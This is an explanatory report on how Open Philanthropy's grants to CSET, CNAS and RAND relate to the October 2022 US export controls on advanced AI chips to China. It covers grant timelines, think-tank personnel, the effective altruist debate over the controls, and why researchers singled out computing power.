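# Philanthropy-funded think tanks and the origins of US chip controls on China

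## What are the chip controls of October 2022, and who are the think tanks in this story?

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. An export control is a law or rule that forbids sending a listed item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Much of the published case for these controls had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that fears advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

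The controls replaced a policy of letting China buy chip technology as long as it stayed a generation or two behind the US. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced the change three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech of 16 September. He said the government had used a "sliding scale", on which America needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data. The sliding scale freed an older generation of chips for sale to China with every American advance, whereas under the new doctrine the limit can stay fixed while American chips improve, so the gap widens. Sullivan also said that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well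 as keep technology from them. The law firm Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), treated the speech as a preview of the October rules and described the approach as "technology containment".

The government also stopped trying to distinguish military from civilian buyers in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, explains why. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres bought them through shell companies instead and kept building world-leading machines. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts the best commercial technology at the army's disposal, made it even harder to separate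 military from civilian use. The October 2022 controls therefore cover every buyer in China, even an American company with a data centre there.

BIS justified the controls on the grounds that China's government uses the chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the BIS announcement mentions a danger that AI itself might escape human control. That omission is weak evidence about anyone's private motives, because the law behind the rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives BIS its powers for reasons of national security and foreign policy. An official with other worries would still have had to justify the controls on those grounds.

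### From design to data centre

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries up to tens of billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's A100, is a processor designed for the many parallel calculations that AI training requires, and making one involves more than one country.

Nvidia and its rival AMD, both in California, design chips but own no factories. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software. The three leading suppliers of this software, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, have their headquarters in the US, although Siemens of Germany owns Mentor. The designer then sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan usually makes the leading AI chips.

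The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a thin disc of pure silicon. For each layer, machines lay down a film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch away the unwanted material. The cycle repeats for months, with inspections along the way. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. American and Japanese firms make most of the other chipmaking equipment, and Japan also supplies much of the silicon and the chemicals. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Cloud companies and AI developers buy the finished chips in servers and link thousands of them to get the computing power, or compute, that large AI models require.

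China had its own chip designers and foundries in 2022, but the foundries depended on foreign machines. According to CSIS, every advanced chip factory in the world needed American technology, and many machines also needed the supplier's engineers on site to keep running. A chokepoint is a production step that so few suppliers can perform that their governments can deny it to other countries. CSIS counted four that the United States controlled: AI chip designs, design software, chipmaking equipment and the components inside that equipment.

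The October 2022 controls used all four at once to answer an objection critics had raised the month before. In early September, news emerged that the Commerce Department had ordered Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Nvidia then had about 95 percent of AI chip sales there, by one brokerage's estimate, and critics warned that the order would hand those customers to Chinese designers, who could use the income to catch up. CSIS thought this reasoning was sound but incomplete. The October rules also stopped Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made abroad. They cut off Chinese factories from the machines for making those chips at home, and Chinese toolmakers from the American parts they would need to build such machines.

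### How an export control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, which describes each item by what it can do. A company that wants to sell a listed item has to check its destination, buyer and intended use. If the rules require a licence, the company applies to BIS, which decides largely according to a policy it has set in advance. For AI chips above the performance limit, and for equipment going to advanced factories owned by Chinese companies, that policy was a "presumption of denial". The rule therefore legally required a licence but, as CSIS observed, was a ban in practice. BIS applied a softer standard to advanced factories in China with multinational owners, deciding case by case.

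A control can also apply to the buyer instead of the product. The Entity List names foreign organisations that can receive US goods only with a licence, and a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it. The US government had used the list against the telecoms company Huawei from 2019. The Intel case exposed the list's weakness, which is that a firm not on the list can buy for one that is. In its 7 October announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already listed. It also published a second rule, aimed at governments that obstruct American inspectors. If a government holds up a check on a company for 60 days, BIS puts the company on a warning list, and after a further 60-day process the company can be added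 to the Entity List.

The most far-reaching part of the controls is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. Because the foundry uses American machines, the October 2022 controls require it to get a US licence to fill the order, even though neither company is American and the chip never passes through the United States. A foundry that filled the order without a licence would risk losing its supply of American machines, which it cannot replace.

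*U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, an outline from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, explains that the package also restricted people. US citizens, residents and companies now needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips, even if no American product changed hands.

BIS issued the main rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. The equipment restrictions applied the same day, the restrictions on people on 12 October and the restrictions on AI chips on 21 October, while the public had 60 days to comment. Anyone who wanted to shape the first version had to do it earlier, in private or in print, which is one reason it matters who was writing about chips in the years before.

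### Think tanks and the people in them

A think tank is a research organisation that tries to inform government policy, and most in Washington are non-profits. Their staff write reports, brief officials and testify before Congress. They have little to sell, so their funding comes from foundations, companies, rich individuals and governments (sometimes foreign ones), often as a grant for work on a subject the donor cares about. A donor can therefore decide which questions get studied without dictating the answers.

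Think tank staff move in and out of government because each new US president appoints roughly 4,000 people to top jobs. Many of those who leave spend the next term at a think tank, drafting policies they hope to carry out when they return. Experts can also go on secondment, a temporary government post during which their home institution keeps paying them.

White House officials spoke at think tank events in the weeks around the chip controls. On 30 September 2022 the Brookings Institution, one of the oldest think tanks, held a conversation with Tarun Chhabra, who had previously worked at CSET. The transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), gives his post as senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff in the White House. In the week after the controls, Sullivan launched Biden's National Security Strategy at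 an event hosted by Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and CNAS, according to CNAS (2022). In a second set of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he thanked the audience there as "both the future and present of our national security enterprise". These events show close ties between think tanks and the White House, but not that a think tank wrote the rule.

CSET opened in January 2019 inside Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, led by Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It studies how new technologies affect security and has a strong interest in China, which continues in reports such as *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*.

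The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is older and has a wider mix of donors, including defence companies. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, two former Pentagon officials, founded it in 2007. Campbell was running Asia policy in Biden's White House when the controls came out. CNAS works on defence and foreign policy in general, and AI is one of its programmes.

RAND, in California, is much larger than either. It began in the 1940s as a research project for the US air force, and it still gets most of its money from government contracts. Matheny became its president in July 2022.

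### The foundation and its ideas

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away money that comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to the charities that did the most good per dollar. Mosquito nets against malaria became the standard example.

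Funders moved from mosquito nets to AI through longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. A disaster that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing, so longtermists give great weight to even a small chance of one. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes them as wanting today's decisions about AI to take account of the people who come later. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, acted on the concern early and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *Project Tailwind*, its recent appeal for new AI safety projects, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI."

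Sources disagree about how far AI now dominates the movement's giving. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development have received much more money than AI for many years. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at about $840 million, with nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk, most of it AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. Both may be right, because Robinson described the whole movement over many years and Jacobin counted one funder in one year. Jacobin's count is more relevant to the foundation that paid for CSET, but it doesn't show that foundation's priorities in 2019.

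In September 2026 the movement became a target of the Trump administration. Scribner reports that officials argued the movement's worries about safety would make America fall behind China. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), on Fox News, relayed critics' charge that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". The complaint about China is odd given the chip controls, since the same foundation had paid for much of the published argument for holding China back.

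### Timeline

The controls have changed several times since 2022 and are still changing. In November 2026 BIS restricted the sale of AI chips to overseas data centres that Chinese companies could use to get round the ban (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Meanwhile, the government has been licensing exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the A100. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, the research firm Rhodium Group estimates that withdrawing those licences and strictly enforcing the other controls would double America's lead in compute in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms can use to twelve times. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, is more sceptical and judges that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

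| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET opens at Georgetown with money from Open Philanthropy |
| Early 2021 | Biden takes office; Chhabra and others from CSET join the White House staff |
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, a body that Congress created, delivers its final report |
| July 2022 | CNAS gets its first large AI grant from Open Philanthropy; BIS tells Congress that it is reviewing its China controls |
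| September 2022 | The order to Nvidia and AMD becomes public; Sullivan announces the new doctrine |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the October 2022 controls |
| 2023 | RAND gets its first large AI grants from Open Philanthropy; Politico begins to report on the foundation's influence in Washington |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| September 2026 | Trump officials attack effective altruism; Fox News reports on Moskovitz's funding |
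| November 2026 | BIS issues its rule on overseas data centres; Jacobin publishes its count of the foundation's grants |

The grant dates help show how much of this policy could have come from research paid for by people worried about AI catastrophe. The foundation's large AI grants to RAND began only in 2023, too late to affect the October 2022 controls, and its first large one to CNAS came when BIS was already reviewing its policy. CSET had more than three years to influence the controls.

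It is harder to say when fear of AI became a motive for chip controls. In the 2026 debate, people explicitly link the two. Anthropic, an AI company that wants to slow the most advanced development for safety, also wants tighter chip controls, and Rhodium Group explains the reasoning that America can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. That doesn't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy or CSET reasoned this way in 2019. Many people in Washington who had never thought about longtermism wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army.

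## Who paid for the research, and why?

Open Philanthropy publishes the amount, date and purpose of its grants, so anyone can check whether the money behind the chip research came before or after the October 2022 controls. Open Philanthropy chooses the grants, and Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna give away their money, pays for most of them and keeps its own list. The table lists the main AI grants to CSET, CNAS and RAND.

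### The grants and their dates

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Distance from the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | CNAS | $400,352 | Outreach by Richard Danzig on technological risk | 4 years before |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Opening the centre, over five years | 3 years 9 months before |
| 2020 | RAND | $30,751 | Planning research on AI reliability | About 2 years before |
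| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | 1 year 9 months before |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | 1 year 2 months before |
| September 2021 | CNAS | $101,187 | Working group on military AI | 1 year 1 month before |
| July 2022 | CNAS | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years | 3 months before |
| 7 October 2022 | | | BIS issues the controls | |
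| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | 6 months after |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | The same, plus a graduate school and a China centre | 1 year after |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Training programme and research fund | 1 year 6 months after |
| 2024, probably July | RAND | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | About 1 year 9 months after |
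| After July 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | At least 1 year 9 months after |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | 2 years 7 months after |
| 2025 | CNAS | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years | More than 2 years after |

Open Philanthropy had committed about $102 million to CSET before the controls came out, roughly 95 percent of the money in the rows above 7 October 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the first and largest grant and explains the foundation's reasons. The foundation made the second and third grants well before the first was due to run out.

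The first large AI grants to CNAS and RAND came too late to pay for much of the analysis behind the rule. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* dates the CNAS award to July 2022. The foundation's list shows only one earlier AI grant to RAND, $30,751 from Open Philanthropy for the researcher Andrew Lohn to explore ways of checking that AI systems are reliable.

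If the foundation's money helped produce the case for chip controls, it did so almost entirely through CSET, the only one of the three with large-scale support at the time. The dates can't show that the research influenced the government.

CNAS had received smaller sums since August 2017, when a first grant paid for a report by Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Open Philanthropy renewed and enlarged that grant a year later, according to its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. It also gave CNAS $24,350 to plan possible projects on AI governance. The 2021 working group brought together experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy described the group's task as looking for confidence-building measures, steps that rival states take to avoid starting a war by mistake. The grant for the group is unusual in the history of the chip controls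 because it paid for Americans and Chinese to meet. Its date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, a copy of the foundation's records.

Open Philanthropy also funded CSIS, whose paper described the four chokepoints in the October rule. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists CSIS among the recipients of 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly for AI governance.

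Published accounts disagree about two of the amounts. CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its funding by $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025, whereas Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* gives $38.92 million. CSET's figure probably combines this AI grant with a separate $3.33 million grant to study risky research in biology, which Good Ventures lists as following the August 2021 award. The two grants total $42.25 million. Open Philanthropy first put the July 2022 grant to CNAS at $4,816,710, but Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in April 2024, so anyone writing in 2023 would have found a lower figure than the current one.

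Open Philanthropy was still CSET's dominant donor in 2024, and the only one in the top band of CSET's *2024 Annual Report*, for gifts of $10 million or more. The Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation were among those in the band below. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among the donors of 2025, under that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving, and the top band starts at $1 million. This doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CSET, because the list covers only gifts made in 2025 and CSET had expected the earlier money to last into that year. The smallest donors, who gave between $1,000 and $14,999, include Danzig and Nvidia, the company whose chips the controls keep out of China. CNAS meanwhile received a second and larger AI grant, of $8.3 million, from Good Ventures.

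### How much say the foundation kept

Two of the three CSET grants were for "general support", so the centre could spend the money on whatever it thought most useful. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said in CSET's announcement that this let researchers choose the most important topics without having to produce something for a donor every few months. When the foundation explained the founding grant, it wrote that CSET would inform decisions on "AI, computing, and potentially other high-impact emerging technologies", and did not mention chips or export controls. These records show no sign that a donor ordered research on chip controls. The foundation influenced the research earlier, by choosing which people to fund and what field they would work in.

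The RAND gifts left even more to the recipient's discretion. In an ordinary project grant, the donor and the recipient agree on a piece of work and a budget, and the recipient reports back on both. Open Philanthropy instead gave RAND money "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The money belonged to RAND, but Matheny decided which of its activities to fund. He put the first $5.5 million into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. With the $10.5 million given in October 2023, he also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

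The foundation repeated the arrangement at least four times. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a gift of $2.5 million in April 2024, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another of the same amount a year later. The $5 million gift came between these two, and so, probably, did the $6 million that Matheny assigned to RAND's technology and security centre, according to Open Philanthropy. The AI gifts add up to $32 million. Open Philanthropy gave a further $14 million, also at Matheny's discretion, for RAND's work on preventing pandemics and biological attacks.

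A discretionary gift gives a donor less control over individual studies than a project grant does. It also ties the money closely to one person, in this case Matheny. The foundation said it had been impressed by his work at IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research arm), at CSET and in the White House. By 2023 it had known him for at least four years and had a good idea of what he would do with the money, so it had little need to attach conditions.

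### Why the foundation chose a security think tank

Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant out of concern about "transformative AI", its term for software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Software could meet this definition without thinking like a person. The foundation wrote that a few narrow systems would qualify if the US and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this accidentally caused a nuclear war. It described its motive for working on such risks as longtermist.

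The foundation reasoned that if AI kept improving fast, governments would face growing pressure to act, and a big funding decision or new regulation could do great good or great harm depending on details nobody could yet foresee. Preparing good advisers therefore seemed a better investment than promoting a particular policy. The foundation thought officials in national security and foreign policy most needed advice, because they were "often overly focused on technological superiority" and so neglected accidents and arms races. It also feared "use it or lose it" attacks, in which a country strikes first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. Officials who understood these dangers might avoid making them worse.

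The foundation needed people such officials would listen to. It asked leaders in defence and intelligence privately about Matheny and found that they respected him. It also thought he broadly shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible". He had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes meat grown without animals. His founding team included William Hannas, formerly the CIA's lead analyst of open sources on Chinese science, and a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy itself before spending nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

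CSET set itself three goals: to follow technology abroad, especially in countries that concerned US policymakers; to write reports with practical policy options; and to prepare staff and students for government jobs. The third was a goal from the start, so when CSET's people later went into government, this was one of the outcomes the foundation had funded.

Open Philanthropy also drew encouragement from a Cold War precedent. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In one of its reports, Ash Carter and colleagues warned that Soviet weapons could fall into the wrong hands. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the senators' bill, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.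 Open Philanthropy said in late 2020 that stories like this "help inspire and inform" its AI grants, though it added that it was not suggesting that AI needed aggressive arms control. With chips, too, a foundation would pay for a report and one of the report's authors would help write the law.

The foundation admitted several risks when it made the grant. Nobody understood advanced AI well, so it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter and bringing on regulation too soon. As a new organisation, it was bound to meet unforeseen problems. The grant also depended so heavily on Matheny that the foundation would have to reconsider its support if he left. The foundation continued to fund CSET after he left for the White House, and Murdick was already in charge when CSET announced the enlarged funding.

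In its case for the grant, Open Philanthropy had written that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the worst risks much greater, but it didn't list the danger that a centre advising the US government on competition with China might end up encouraging that pursuit. It may have thought that Matheny's caution made this unlikely, but this was the risk that would divide people worried about AI when the controls came out.

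The foundation did describe the general problem, in its account of its AI governance grants. It called it "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. It used an invented example to show why this matters so much to a donor. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is

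0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units.

Now suppose that a second grant has the same chance of success, but that part of the chance of failure is a 20 percent risk of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units.

Although the second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, it is worth half as much as the first. The foundation was happy to fund projects that would probably achieve nothing, an approach it called "hits-based giving", but it was much more wary of projects that could backfire.

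Chip controls on China seem to be a policy of the second kind. The foundation didn't discuss them, but in a similar example it asked whether tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe would reduce the danger, or raise it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. It also said it had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because its views were changing too quickly. Less than two years before the controls, the foundation had publicly committed itself to better advice on competition between great powers, but had not taken a public position there on what that advice should be.

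### From AI catastrophe to national security

Matheny had worked in both of the fields that the foundation wanted to connect. Before he joined the intelligence agencies, he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival and which Open Philanthropy also funded from 2017. Seven months after CSET's launch, he gave a public lecture on CSET's approach at a similar institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The announcement by CSER (2019) mentions both his time at Oxford and his intelligence work.

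*Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced the foundation's support for CSET, a centre for policy analysis on security and technology, on 28 February 2019. Matheny told the press that day that AI would bring great benefits and "also introduce new risks" (The Washington Post, *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said the main worry about current AI was how easily it broke or could be fooled. He expected such systems to lead to something closer to "digital Flubber", named after the bouncing goo in a film, and not to Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

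Matheny wanted CSET to study how the US could compete effectively "while also cooperating internationally on issues of safety and security and ethics". One stream of research would measure each country's strength in AI, including its hardware. A second would cover how to design "strategic trade" policies for a global competition in AI, and a third how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation that might lead to war. Trade restrictions were thus on CSET's agenda from the beginning, more than three years before the October 2022 controls.

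People who feared the end of the world did talk about defence partly because defence officials would listen. The foundation had said that it wanted to reach those officials, and presenting AI as a matter of national security and rivalry between states was an obvious way to do it. But Matheny's description of AI in 2019 was also accurate, and people at CSET seem to have meant what they said about their priorities. Toner discussed them that July on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had the same main donor as CSET. Asked about AI that could reason in general, like a person, she said it was "not something that I consider in my day job", though she found it interesting to read about on weekends. She explained that CSET had to produce work that would help with decisions in the near term (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*).

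The foundation didn't need to hide its motives, because it didn't ask its grantees to share its fears. It said it would support work likely to improve the outcome of transformative AI "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI". A CSET analyst could therefore study Chinese chip factories for ordinary national security reasons, while the foundation paid for the work in the hope of improving how transformative AI turned out.

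Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) put the worry about AI in military terms more fully than anything Matheny or Toner said. It started from a belief its Pentagon readers already held, that American forces should have better technology than any opponent. Danzig accepted this but pointed out that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Deterrence, the usual argument for superiority, works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it does nothing to prevent an accident.

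Danzig also argued that superiority could make accidents more likely. New military technologies soon spread, often to countries that spend less on safety. More countries then have more complicated systems, which interact in ways no designer has tested. He called some of the results "emergent effects", because nobody could find them by inspecting a single part, and cited the First World War as an example. He thought keeping a human in charge of each system would help little, and less over time. He concluded that the American security establishment would, on a number of occasions, "lose control of what it creates".

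Losing control of a powerful machine is also what people worried about AI catastrophe fear most. Danzig presented it as one more hazard of military technology, like those of nuclear weapons, aviation and engineered germs. His practical advice to the armed forces was to plan for accidents as well as attacks, and to design systems from the outset so that failures do limited damage. His hardest proposal was that the US work with its opponents on shared controls, accident reporting and treaties, because a virus or an AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could harm the US too.

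The report reached its intended audience. According to CNAS (2018), speakers at its launch in June 2018 included a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from IARPA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The foundation later paid for a similar report from WestExec, a consulting firm co-founded by Michèle Flournoy, who had also co-founded CNAS. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records a $540,000 contract in February 2020 for the report, which was aimed at the Department of Defense. "Assurance" here means good evidence that a system will do what its makers intend. AI safety researchers want such evidence, and military commanders would want it for their weapons.

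Danzig's argument can support chip controls or count against them. If dangerous technology becomes more dangerous as it spreads to countries with lower standards, that is a reason to keep the best chips from those countries. But the doctrine Sullivan announced in September 2022 was an outright pursuit of technological superiority, and the foundation had cited Danzig to warn against that pursuit. Cutting a country off from chips also makes it harder to agree on shared controls with that country.

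### The argument among people worried about AI

Effective altruists began debating the controls online within a week of the announcement, and had evidently not organised a campaign for them. The person who opened the discussion had pieced together the rule from news reports and think tank commentary, and was surprised by its strength and by how little the movement had discussed it. This is decent evidence about the wider membership, but weak evidence about the few people at CSET or Open Philanthropy who worked on the subject. Participants assumed that those people already knew.

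Supporters of the controls thought that China would fall behind without advanced chips, and that the leading Western developers could then spend longer testing their systems for safety without fear that a less careful rival would overtake them. Two of those developers, OpenAI and DeepMind, at least said they were worried about catastrophe. Washington also seemed open to persuasion, since two senators, Rob Portman and Gary Peters, had proposed a bill that would require the government to assess risks to human survival. One participant guessed that the controls would set China back by perhaps a few years, but also mentioned that Chinese researchers had already trained a large model, CodeGeeX, entirely on Chinese chips. Another replied that TSMC had manufactured those chips for Huawei and that the new rule would stop it from doing so.

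Critics replied that the controls could speed up the AI race they were meant to help the United States win. They argued that the United States had just told China that AI would decide who held power in the coming decades, and that Beijing would probably respond by putting more money and talent into it. A participant who had taught at a Chinese university said that many of the students there already saw learning about AI as a patriotic duty. China might also build a chip industry that didn't depend on the West, and the United States would then lose its best bargaining tool, the ability to offer chips in return for safety standards. The controls could also harm cooperation on climate change and pandemics.

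The risk of war worried the critics most. Countries that trade heavily with each other have more to lose from fighting, and the controls reduced that trade in an industry centred on Taiwan. One critic thought it would be better to lose Taiwan than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percent. But some scholars think war is most likely when a rising power is about to overtake an established one. If they are right, delaying China's rise might also delay the danger. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know which effect was larger, and the person who started the discussion noted that the evidence on trade and peace is mixed.

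Both sides were guessing how careful China would be. One supporter wrote that the country more or less didn't care about catastrophic risks from AI. Others asked what evidence there was that its government cared less than the American one. They pointed to the *Beijing AI Principles*, published by a Chinese research institute in 2019, which called for countries to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence. In a later reply, someone who had surveyed the literature on Chinese AI cited regular reports of Chinese experts discussing AI's dangers. Statements of principles don't bind laboratories, but neither do the worries that OpenAI and DeepMind had expressed.

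The supporters' case also has a problem that better knowledge of China would not solve. A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country uses the time to be careful, and the October 2022 controls did not require American companies to slow down or test anything. In 2026 Anthropic tried to address this by supporting both a slower pace at home and tighter controls on China. In 2022 the government had adopted only the controls, probably for reasons that had little to do with slowing AI at home. One participant in the debate thought it very unlikely that fear of transformative AI had influenced the White House at all, since by then almost every government and large company was calling AI the future.

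CSET had published no simple case for keeping AI out of Chinese hands. In the July 2019 interview, Toner said she had recently testified to a commission that advises Congress on China and warned its members against treating AI as a "widget" that they could lock inside America's borders. Researchers share nearly all their results freely online, she said, and would resent being told to stop. US export rules can also treat a foreigner's work on controlled technology in an American laboratory as an export, so broad controls on AI research would drive away the foreign talent that the American lead depended on. She thought it was too early to speak of an arms race, and would have preferred to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate, if the politics had allowed it. She was objecting to controls on ideas and software, which anyone with an internet connection can copy, whereas chips have to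 be made in a factory and shipped across a border.

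## Why did the researchers single out computing power?

In 2020 CSET's researchers based their case for export controls on this difference between software and chips. In April, CSET's *AI Chips*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, explained the economics of the hardware. In August, CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, by Ben Buchanan, described the place of hardware in AI as a whole. Buchanan, who joined the White House staff the following year, drew the conclusions for policy towards China in an article for Foreign Affairs, which Al Majalla also published as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*.

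The researchers argued that compute is the input to AI that a government can withhold. They reasoned that progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that the most capable systems need enormous amounts of compute. Algorithms and data spread easily between countries, but chips are physical objects that a customs officer can count, and only a few firms can make the best ones.

### The AI triad

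Buchanan summed up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called the three ingredients the AI triad, though he noted that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way. His main example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm that predicts the next word using around 175 billion parameters, the numbers a system adjusts as it learns. Then they ran it for days on high-performance computers.

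In his magazine article, Buchanan complained that policymakers worried about data and algorithms but treated compute as a "boring commodity". He thought China did well in the first two, because its government collected huge amounts of data and its companies wrote good algorithms. But China still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced inside the country.

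Buchanan pointed out that GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless without enough computing power. That is true, but the computers would have been just as useless without the data, so this doesn't explain why a government should concentrate on compute. The explanation is that compute is easier to control. Khan and Mann wrote that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are "not effective targets for controls", which left the hardware. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short version of the same research, estimated that only 8.5 percent of the world's chip factory capacity could make state-of-the-art AI chips. American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all of it. (CSET covered the question of where to block the supply chain in other papers.)

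The idea soon spread beyond policy on China. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) treated compute as a way to govern AI in general. Khan and Mann had hinted at this in 2020, when they promised further research on "points of control" to ensure that AI "increases global stability and is broadly beneficial for all". That sounds more like Open Philanthropy's reasons for founding CSET than like a plan to beat China, although Khan and Mann also wrote in the same summary that America and its allies must protect their competitive advantage.

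### What does it cost to use old chips?

China already had older chips and could make more of them. If those were good enough, there would be little point in withholding the newest, so Khan and Mann had to show that old chips were a poor substitute. They did it with a cost model. Over its working life, a chip costs

total cost = cost of producing the chip + (yearly electricity cost × years of use).

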